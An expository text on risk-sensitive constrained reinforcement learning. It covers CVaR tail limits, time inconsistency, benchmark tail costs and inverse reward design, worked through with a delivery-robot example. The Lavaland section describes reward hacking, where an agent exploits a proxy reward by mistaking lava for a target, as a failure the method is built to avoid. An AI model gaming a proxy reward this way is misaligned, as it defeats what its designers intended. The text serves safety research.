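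### Rewriting the tail limit as an average

The definition of CVaR contains a threshold $w$, and the trick is to let the agent choose it. Write

$$H(\pi,w) = w + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-w)^+\big].$$

A small increase in $w$ raises the first term by the same amount and reduces the excess $(C-w)^+$ by that amount in every episode that costs more than $w$. The slope of $H$ in $w$ is therefore $1 - P(C>w)/\alpha$, so $H$ falls while more than a share $\alpha$ of episodes cost more than $w$, and rises once fewer do. If costs vary smoothly, exactly a share $\alpha$ of episodes cost more than $w$ at the minimum, so $w$ is the value at risk. The second term is then the average amount by which those episodes exceed $w$, and adding $w$ gives their average cost, which is the CVaR.

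A policy meets the tail limit exactly when some $w$ brings $H(\pi,w)$ down to $d$ or below. If the CVaR is within the limit, the minimising $w$ will do. In the other direction, the CVaR is the smallest value of $H$, so it can't exceed $d$ if any $w$ gives $H(\pi,w)\le d$. Chow and colleagues use this equivalence to replace the tail limit with

$$\max_{\pi,\,w} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-w)^+\big] \le d.$$

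For any fixed $w$, this is an ordinary limit on an average, where the cost is the excess over $w$ and the budget is $\alpha(d-w)$.

Suppose the delivery robot has $w=15$ and $\alpha$ at 10%. Routes B and C have no excess because they never exceed 15. Route A exceeds it by 85 in one trip out of ten, an average of 8.5, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives 85. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the new constraint, A scores $10-85\lambda$, B scores 8 and C scores 4, omitting a constant common to all three. The robot now takes route B at any $\lambda$ above about 0.024.

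The threshold also gives the best mixture. If the robot takes A on a share $p$ of its trips and B on the rest, then $H = 15 + 85p$, which stays within 25 if $p$ is at most $10/85$, or about 11.8%.

With a badly chosen threshold such as $w=0$, the excess equals the cost, so the penalty is again proportional to mean cost and the robot never chooses B.

### Why the policy needs the cost so far

As with the squared penalty on bumps, the amount a bump adds to the excess over $w$ depends on the running cost. If $w = 15$, a bump of cost 1 adds nothing to the excess when the robot has had three bumps so far, and adds 1 when it has had fifteen.

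Chow and colleagues therefore add a number to the state that starts at $w$ and falls by the cost of each step, with an adjustment for discounting. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ times the amount by which this number is below zero. For fixed $w$ and $\lambda$, the problem is then an ordinary MDP on a larger state space. The construction follows work by Bäuerle and Ott, who showed that the running total contains everything about the past that matters for CVaR.

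The penalty still arrives only at the end, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which actions caused it. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread it over the episode for agents that maximise the CVaR of their return. In terms of cost, and without discounting, the idea is to charge each step for the excess it adds. If $K_t$ is the cost before step $t$, the charge is

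$$(K_t + c_t - w)^+ - (K_t - w)^+.$$

These penalties add up to $(C-w)^+$ for any threshold $w \ge 0$, so the objective is unchanged, but the agent now receives each penalty at the step that causes it. Muni and colleagues also fix a problem with value-based RL, which repeatedly applies an update, the Bellman operator, until the estimated values stop changing. With the end-of-episode penalty and bounded value estimates, the only estimate that stops changing is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no basis for choosing actions. With the redistributed penalty, the estimates converge to the right values.

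### Learning the policy, threshold and multiplier together

The simplest algorithm in Chow and colleagues' paper repeats four steps, written here for an agent that maximises return. The policy's parameters are $\theta$, and the step sizes are $\eta_w,\eta_\theta,\eta_\lambda$.

1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes and record the return $R_j$ and cost $C_j$ of each.
2. Move the threshold towards the value at risk: $w \leftarrow w - \eta_w\,\lambda\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{\alpha N}\,\#\{j : C_j \ge w\}\big)$.
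3. Improve the policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\,\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi_j)\,\big[R_j - \tfrac{\lambda}{\alpha}(C_j-w)^+\big]$.
4. Adjust the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\big[w + \tfrac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_j (C_j-w)^+ - d\big]\big)$.

In step 2, if 20 of 100 episodes have a cost of at least $w$ and $\alpha$ is 10%, the bracket is $1-2=-1$, so the threshold rises. In step 3, $P_\theta(\xi_j)$ is the probability of episode $\xi_j$ under the policy, and the update makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to its penalised return. Step 4 is the usual multiplier update, with $H$ in place of the mean cost. The full algorithm keeps all three quantities within bounds. If $\lambda$ settles at its upper bound, the algorithm doubles the bound and continues.

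The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that the threshold adapts fastest and the multiplier slowest. Each policy update therefore uses a threshold that already fits the current policy, and each multiplier update uses a policy that has already adapted to the current multiplier. Szepesvári criticised this ordering in algorithms for mean budgets, because a policy that adapts faster than the multiplier can swing between extremes. Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges with probability 1 to a policy that is locally optimal, though not necessarily globally optimal. The proof assumes a smoothly parameterised policy, episodes of bounded length and at least one policy strictly within the limit.

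The delivery robot can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Suppose it takes A on a quarter of its trips and C on the rest, with $w=0$ and $\lambda=0.06$. The CVaR is then exactly 25. At this threshold, a trip on B earns a reward of 8 but incurs a penalty of $0.06 \times 150 = 9$, so it scores $-1$, while A and C both score 4. Taking B more often therefore lowers the robot's score, and the threshold stays at 0 until B makes up more than 7.5% of trips. The robot can remain at a mean reward of 5.5, the same as it gets from tightening the mean budget.

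The estimates are also noisy, because with 100 episodes and $\alpha$ at 10%, only about ten episodes contribute to the cost part of the policy update once the threshold is set. Chow and colleagues' actor-critic versions reduce the noise by learning a value function that predicts future cost from the enlarged state.

A better search algorithm would not fully remove the difficulty. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth and Fu (2018) survey algorithms for several risk measures and conclude that guaranteeing a global optimum is computationally impractical. Their hardness results concern variance. Finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard even if the agent knows exactly how the environment works.

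### What the Lagrangian still guarantees

In a finite CMDP with a budget on the mean, $\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ equals the best return achievable within the budget. This property, called *strong duality*, can fail when the constraint limits the tail instead of the mean.

Suppose the robot's tail limit were 10. If the robot takes B on two thirds of its trips and C on one third, its mean cost is 10 and its mean reward is 6.67, but its CVaR is still 15 because trips on B fill the whole worst tenth. The best policy within the tail limit takes A on 10% of trips and C on the rest, for a mean reward of 4.6. But the Lagrangian with CVaR in place of mean cost has a minimum of 6.67, at $\lambda = 4/15$, which no permitted policy can achieve. Strong duality depends on costs mixing in proportion when two policies are mixed, which is true of mean cost but not of CVaR.

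Fixing $w$ turns the constraint back into an average and restores the guarantee. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use this in an algorithm that searches over thresholds in an outer loop, adjusts the multipliers for the current thresholds, and trains a policy by ordinary RL on the resulting reward. For each fixed set of thresholds, strong duality holds if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. The whole procedure is exact if such a policy exists for every set of thresholds in a region that contains the best ones.

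In practice nobody knows that region in advance, so the algorithm must search more widely and may settle on a local solution. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because each update of the thresholds and multipliers requires a nearly optimal policy. Lee and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including Chow and colleagues', for showing no meaningful relation between the relaxed problem and the original one. They leave open whether full strong duality holds unconditionally in their own setting. It does not hold unconditionally for limits on the total cost of an episode, as the example of the robot with a limit of 10 shows.

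Their method covers a family of risk measures, the *optimized certainty equivalents*. For an uncertain reward $Z$, these have the form

$$\sup_t \big\{\, t + \mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)] \,\big\}.$$

One interpretation is that the agent takes a sure amount $t$ now and values the remainder, which may be negative, with a utility function $g$ that penalises losses. Setting $g(u) = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha}(-u)^+$ gives CVaR. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) points out that other choices of $g$ give the mean-variance criterion and entropic risk, which weights outcomes exponentially.

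Lee and colleagues apply the measure to single steps. Their CVaR averages the worst fraction of all the agent's steps, weighted by discounting, regardless of episode. The transformed reward then depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to track its cost so far. This suits harms that are severe in a single moment, such as driving much too fast. But it counts ten collisions in one episode the same as one collision in each of ten episodes, so it doesn't limit the worst episodes.

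If each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, the CVaR over steps is the share of steps with cost 1 divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. Limiting this CVaR to a value below 1 is therefore equivalent to setting a stricter budget on the mean cost.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose the delivery robot passes a traffic light that is green on 10% of trips. It plans to take A when the light is green and B otherwise. The CVaR of this plan is $15 + 85 \times 0.1 = 23.5$, which is within the limit of 25. If the light is green and the robot recalculates from that point, the rest of its plan has a CVaR of 100, which is over the limit, so it switches to B. A robot that always does this never collects the extra reward that the limit allowed. This conflict between the plan made at the start and the plan that looks best later is called *time inconsistency*.

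A mean budget can cause the same conflict whenever it requires a random choice. CVaR can cause it even without a constraint. Suppose that on one trip in ten the bridge is blocked, which costs the robot 200 whatever it does. Before setting out, a robot that minimises the CVaR of its cost at 10% has no preference between A and B on the other trips, because the blocked trips already make up the worst tenth of outcomes. Once it has crossed the bridge safely, it strongly prefers B under the same criterion, because B has a CVaR of 15 and A has a CVaR of 100.

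A robot can avoid the conflict by keeping the threshold and multiplier it chose at the start. With those fixed, its problem is an ordinary MDP whose state includes the cost so far, and a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. The conflict arises when the robot recalculates, because this resets the threshold as if the trip had just begun.

The alternative is a *nested* risk measure, which applies CVaR at each step to the risk of everything that follows. Nested measures are consistent over time, but they can be far stricter. In the traffic light example, the worst tenth of lights are the green ones, and the CVaR after a green light is 100, so the nested risk of the plan is also 100. Muni and colleagues note that nested measures often make agents overly conservative and have values that are harder to interpret. They also cite two recent papers showing that a popular way of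 breaking the start-of-episode CVaR into steps, which several earlier algorithms use, doesn't find the optimal policy.

As with the coin toss under a mean budget, the choice depends on who bears the losses. The start-of-trip CVaR suits a limit for a whole fleet, but not one meant to protect the people on a particular trip.

### Learning the distribution of cost

Many deep RL algorithms train a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward or cost will follow an action. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) proposes Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), whose safety critic predicts a distribution of future cost. WCSAC limits the CVaR of that distribution and adapts the weight on safety to enforce this limit.

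The simpler version assumes a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its CVaR is

$$\mu + \frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. At 10% this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. Yang warns that the approximation may underestimate the cost, and route A shows how. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, which gives an estimate of about 63, when the true CVaR is 100. That is still enough to reject A. But if each accident cost 39, the estimate would be 24.4 and the route would pass a limit of 25 with a true CVaR of 39.

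Yang's other version learns the quantiles of the distribution without assuming its shape. It is more conservative and works better in complex environments. In Yang's experiments, both versions controlled risk better than methods that constrain the expected cost.

The tail limit applies to the cost of the whole episode, including what the agent has already accumulated, but both kinds of critic predict only the discounted cost from the current state onwards. In effect, they recalculate the tail at every step, like the robot at the traffic light. Muni and colleagues cite a proof that several risk-sensitive methods built on learned distributions optimise neither the start-of-episode CVaR nor a nested one.

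### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL adds the remaining fraction of the budget to the agent's state. This fraction starts at $z_0=1$ and falls by the share of the budget used at each step, $z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t/d$. Once it drops below zero, a penalty replaces the task reward. The method aims to keep every episode within budget, which is stricter than a tail limit.

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues also track the cost so far but use a milder penalty. They subtract $\lambda$ times an episode's total cost from its reward, but only if the episode exceeds the budget. For the delivery robot, A scores $10-10\lambda$, as with an ordinary Lagrangian, but B now keeps its full 8, so the robot takes B at any $\lambda$ above 0.2.

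Raising $\lambda$ moves the agent from no constraint towards a ban on any episode over budget. Jiang and colleagues prove that when $\lambda$ is above a certain finite value, every optimal policy satisfies the mean budget. A preprint of the same work, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), gives a similar bound for limits on the probability of exceeding the budget. An ordinary Lagrangian has no such guarantee for the probability. For example, the robot on route A goes over budget on one trip in ten at every multiplier from 0 to 0.6.

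These theorems guarantee that a policy is permitted, but not that it is the best permitted policy. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the cost limit is 4. Two paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The agent must choose each available option at least 10% of the time. An ordinary Lagrangian first satisfies the mean limit at a multiplier of 2.6, while the new penalty does so at 1.1. Both then earn 4 on average. An agent that took one of the two costly paths half the time would earn 5.5 at a mean cost of exactly 4, but raising the multiplier skips this policy.

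Jiang and colleagues also connect their method to what they call a CVaR constraint, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+] \le \beta$. This limits the average excess over the budget, which is related to CVaR but not the same. Setting $w=d$ in the formula for $H$ shows that the true CVaR is then at most $d+\beta/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10\%$, an average excess of 1 allows the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes to be up to 10 over budget. The designer doesn't choose $\beta$ directly, because it depends on $\lambda$ in a way that is hard to know beforehand.

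A remaining budget can also guide planning. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, add a CVaR limit to tree search, which chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. Each node of the tree has its own multiplier and remaining budget. They prove that once the search has visited each node often enough, if the estimated CVaR is within the limit, then with high probability the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most a small error. The required number of visits grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so a limit on the worst 10% ($\alpha = 0.1$) needs a hundred times as many visits as the same bound on a mean. A second version adds a safety margin to the estimate, and this margin shrinks as visits accumulate.

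For some harms, no budget is appropriate. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) designate a set of safe states and try to keep the system inside it indefinitely. The probability that the system has stayed inside decays over time, and the safety objective is to make this long-run decay as slow as possible. They show that this is a risk-sensitive problem with an exponential criterion. One controller learns to stay safe, and another minimises the average running cost.

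### How large the tails are in practice

Most benchmarks report only mean cost, which doesn't show whether a policy is tail-safe. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the tail costs of five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. All five constrain mean cost. Three add a Lagrange multiplier to a common RL method (SAC, TRPO or PPO), and the other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the constraint into each policy update. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot drives to goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25.

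Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Cost of worst 10% | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
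| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine results in this table is tail-safe. Only CPO met the mean budget, so it is the one clear case of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail, though it had almost stopped doing the task. The other eight results mainly show algorithms failing to satisfy the mean constraint they already had.

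Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs). A critic predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation. Some variants use this prediction with a multiplier. Others use it as a gate, so that the agent pursues reward where the critic predicts that it can stay safe and tries to reduce the predicted violation everywhere else.
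- **Budget as state** (4 runs). This is the Sauté RL method.
- **Tail-driven multiplier** (12 runs). The multiplier responds to the tail of recent episodes, but the critic still predicts only the mean cost.
- **Quantile critic** (9 runs). The critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy pays for the highest ones.

As the penalties grew stronger, the return fell towards zero and the tail cost stayed far over budget. On PointGoal1, the cost of the worst 10% of episodes remained above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two methods ran, it stayed between 200 and 420. Each configuration had a single training run, so the individual results are uncertain, but the methods failed in the same way despite their differences.

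Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go. In a separate check on other trained policies, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated cost over large parts of the episode. This would fit a robot that lingers in a hazard, which could produce both a low return and a long tail of high-cost episodes.

### Where tail control succeeded

Their next algorithm, OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), adapts ORAC, an existing method that combines a CVaR penalty with optimistic exploration. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. The policy's penalty is a fixed multiplier times the average of the four highest quantiles, so it covers the worst 25% of predicted costs, although the evaluation uses the worst 10%. While collecting data, the agent also shifts each action slightly in a direction that would be promising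 if reward were at the high end of the critics' estimates and cost at the low end.

Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. They counted a method as safe on a task only if every training run was tail-safe. Most results come from three runs.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: worst 10% | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: worst 10% |
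|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868 | 0 | 3255 | 597 | 3146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2656 | 0.9 | 2909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1617 | 10.7 | 1273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

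OQ-SAC was safe on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. It narrowly missed on Walker2d, where one of five runs had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was safe on Ant and Walker2d, and PPO-Lagrangian was not safe on any of the eight tasks. No method was safe on any navigation task, and on each of them at least one of the two baselines had a lower tail cost than OQ-SAC. The mean was again misleading on PointPush1, where OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, within budget, but a tail cost of 204.

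The successes don't seem to depend on the CVaR penalty. In one variant, Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on the mean of all 16 quantiles, and in another they removed the optimistic shift. Both variants were safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, their returns were also higher than the full method's, at 1246 and 1162 against 877. Tetteh and Fleming didn't remove both components at once, and every variant kept a fixed multiplier chosen for the task, so the choice of multiplier may explain part of the success. When they let the multiplier adapt in a single run on Ant, the return reached 2715 during training, but the final policy scored −628.

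Simply lowering the mean budget also worked in some cases. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian produced a tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah with a return of 1693. With a budget of 5, it produced one on Hopper with a return of 1000. PPO-Lagrangian produced a tail-safe policy on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. Each of these results comes from one training run.

The simpler version of WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on Walker2d or Hopper, where its tail cost averaged 180. Its return on Ant was −683, so it did not accomplish the task there. Tetteh and Fleming fixed its multiplier at 5, whereas Yang's method adapts the weight on safety, so these results do not fully test the original method.

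### What makes a tail controllable

Tetteh and Fleming argue that tail control works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran some of the trained policies for 200 episodes each. With OQ-SAC, all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within budget, and the median returns of these safe episodes were 2931 and 2962, respectively. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

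This describes the difference well but doesn't explain much. If the average over the worst 10% of episodes is within budget, then at least 90% of episodes must be within budget too, so every tail-safe policy has frequent safe episodes by definition. The measurements also come from policies that had already succeeded or failed, so they don't show whether a better policy exists for the navigation tasks. A way to tell this before training would help a designer.

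An experiment in which Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 comes closer to this. They trained OQ-SAC once for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail generally grows with the number of hazards, though the run with two hazards is an exception. No setting is tail-safe. Even with a single hazard, where nine episodes in ten stay within budget and earn a high return, the remaining episodes can still far exceed the budget.

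Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge the main weakness of the comparison, that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. The two groups of tasks differ in their bodies, rewards and hazards, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the results. Each tail estimate is also based on only ten episodes.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the navigation tasks may not be hopeless. On the Goal task, at the same difficulty as PointGoal1, their method had zero cost and a return of 13.56, against 21.89 for an unconstrained agent. It also had zero cost on the Button, Circle and Push tasks, although on Button the return fell from 24.29 to 2.58. Because costs in these tasks are 0 or 1 per step, the method was in effect enforcing a strict mean budget. Lee and colleagues trained for 10 million steps on Goal and 5 million on the other tasks, while Tetteh and Fleming trained for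 one million or fewer. But they averaged only the last ten evaluation episodes, and a policy with a 10% chance of a costly episode would show zero cost in about 35% of such samples.

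## Risk aversion when the intended reward is uncertain

A tail limit only guards against harms that the cost function includes. Suppose route B crosses a kind of paving that the designer had never seen when writing the reward, and the robot's wheels may be damaging it. With probability 0.2, the designer would mind enough to lower the route's reward from 8 to −7. Otherwise the reward stays at 8. This uncertainty is about what the designer wants, so it doesn't average out over many trips. Either all trips on B are worth 8 or all are worth −7.

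| Route | Reward if the damage doesn't matter (80%) | Reward if it does (20%) | Mean reward | CVaR of reward at 20%, over hypotheses | Average cost over the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 8 | −7 | 5 | −7 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A robot that maximises mean reward, with the CVaR of its cost limited to 25, still prefers B to C. A robot that maximises CVaR over the reward hypotheses rejects B, but with no limit on cost it takes A, because accidents don't reduce the reward. The cost limit rules out A, so a robot that uses both kinds of risk aversion and has to choose a single route takes C.

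If the robot can randomise, guarding against the bad hypothesis as well as limiting the tail has the odd side effect of more than doubling accidents. Under the tail limit alone, its best policy takes A on about 12% of trips and B on the rest. When it also guards against the bad hypothesis, it takes A on 25% of trips and C on the rest. Both policies have a cost CVaR of exactly 25. Route C has zero cost, so replacing B with C lets the robot take A more often within the same tail limit.

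### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot needs a set of reward hypotheses before it can avoid actions that score badly under some of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives these hypotheses from the reward that the designer wrote. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and so writes a reward that doesn't mention lava. Taken literally, that reward implies that lava is harmless. *Inverse Reward Design* instead treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind.

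The reward for a path $\xi$ is $\omega\cdot\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts features such as steps on grass and $\omega$ gives each feature a weight. The designer chooses proxy weights $\tilde\omega$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\bar\phi(\tilde\omega)$ be the average feature counts of a robot that optimises the proxy there. If the true weights are $\omega$, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde\omega$ is

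$$P(\tilde\omega \mid \omega,\tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\omega\cdot\bar\phi(\tilde\omega)\big).$$

Designers are therefore likely to write a proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. The number $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. At zero the choice is random, and at large values it is almost always the best available. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution over true rewards:

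$$P(\omega \mid \tilde\omega,\tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\omega\cdot\bar\phi(\tilde\omega)\big)}{Z(\omega)}\,P(\omega), \qquad Z(\omega)=\int \exp\big(\beta\,\omega\cdot\bar\phi(\tilde\omega')\big)\,d\tilde\omega'.$$

The term $Z(\omega)$ accounts for how well other proxies would have done if $\omega$ were the true reward. Without it, any reward function that gives high scores to all behaviour would look probable.

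The training environment has no lava, so the lava count in $\bar\phi$ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava affects neither the numerator nor $Z(\omega)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading the proxy doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero. The robot's belief about grass does change, because the designer's choice affected how the robot behaved on grass.

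Computing $Z(\omega)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a finite sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Maximising the average reward over this distribution would ignore the uncertainty, since it gives the same plan as using the mean weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weight vectors $\omega_i$ and plan for the worst of them, either once for the whole path or separately at every step:

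$$\max_\xi \min_i\ \omega_i\cdot\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_i\ \omega_i\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

The second version is more cautious because it takes the worst case separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses two new surfaces. Under one hypothesis the first surface has a penalty of 10 and the second has none, and under the other the penalties are reversed. The path's total penalty is 10 under either hypothesis, but the per-step version counts it as 20. The per-step version still worked better in their preliminary tests. They suspect the sampling is the reason, because the whole-path version needs a single sampled vector that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

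Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every option's reward doesn't affect ordinary planning, but it can change the worst-case choice if the constant differs between hypotheses. With the original rewards, the worst case is −7 for route B and 4 for route C, so C wins. If each route is instead scored by how much better it is than B, then B scores 0 under both hypotheses, while C scores −4 under one and 11 under the other, so B wins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the best was the average feature counts from the training environment. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, since their test environments closely resembled the training one.

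### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid with dirt, grass, target cells and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared the share of runs in which their robot touched lava with the share for a robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward.

In the first experiment, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. The literal robot drove through lava when that was the shorter route, while the worst-case planner went around it. The second experiment concerned *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly on the proxy without doing what the designer intended. The robot had two sensors that agreed in training, so the proxy could have given weight to either one. At test time, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The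 literal robot could mistake lava for a target, but the worst-case planner went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

The third experiment was more realistic because the robot had no indicator for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one variant, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. The robot then avoided lava about as well as it had with separate indicators, since weights that penalised lava were as likely as the fitted ones. In the other variant, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. All methods did much worse, because there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as a target. The labels did not preserve the evidence that a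 cell was unusual, so the reward hypotheses differed little in how they scored it.

### Balancing the average and the tail

Worst-case planning gives a sampled hypothesis the same influence whether its probability is 20% or 0.1%. Brown and colleagues replace it with a method they call BROIL, which maximises a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR over hypotheses:

$$\max_\pi\ \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[v(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[v(\pi,R)\big].$$

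For the delivery robot with $\alpha$ at 20%, B scores $5\kappa-7(1-\kappa) = 12\kappa-7$ and C scores 4, so the robot chooses B over C only if $\kappa$ is above $11/12$.

This problem is much easier than limiting the CVaR of an episode's cost, which requires the agent to remember its cost so far. Here the quantity inside the CVaR is an expected return, which is linear in the policy's average visit counts, the occupancy measure $u$. With hypotheses $R_i$ of probability $p_i$, the objective becomes

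$$\max_{u,\,w}\ \kappa\sum_i p_i\,R_i\cdot u + (1-\kappa)\Big[w-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,(w-R_i\cdot u)^+\Big],$$

where $u$ must be the occupancy measure of some policy. This is a linear programme, so a standard solver finds the global optimum and the agent needs no extra memory. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one of their tests, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old machine alone is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. They drew 2,000 reward functions and took the CVaR over the worst 1%. With $\kappa=1$, the policy never replaces anything. With $\kappa=0$, it sometimes replaces parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing, and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\kappa$ greatly improved returns in the tail while lowering expected return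 only a little.

In another test, the agent sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walks only on white cells, and the agent must then act in a corner that the demonstration never reached. The policy that maximises mean reward takes a short cut through red cells. Surprisingly, the purely risk-averse policy also takes a short cut, through a single red cell. White cells may have negative rewards too, so the long way round also has a bad worst case. Brown and colleagues' second version applies CVaR to the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, and at low $\kappa$ the resulting policy avoids red cells altogether. The reference point again determines which route counts as cautious, because red is the main risk when the policy is compared with a demonstrator who never stepped on it.

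### Scaling up with a policy gradient

The linear programme needs a finite number of states and a known environment. Javed and colleagues remove both requirements with PG-BROIL. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every hypothesis to estimate each expected return $v_i$.
3. Find the CVaR threshold $w^*$, which is always one of the $v_i$, by trying them all.
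4. Update the policy by an ordinary policy gradient, with each hypothesis weighted by $p_i\big(\kappa + \tfrac{1-\kappa}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i\le w^*]\big)$.

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the hypothesis is in the bad tail and 0 otherwise. If the delivery robot always takes B, with $\kappa=0.5$ and $\alpha=20\%$, the weight of the bad hypothesis rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the weight of the good one falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The extra scoring takes computation but no additional trips, which usually use the most resources.

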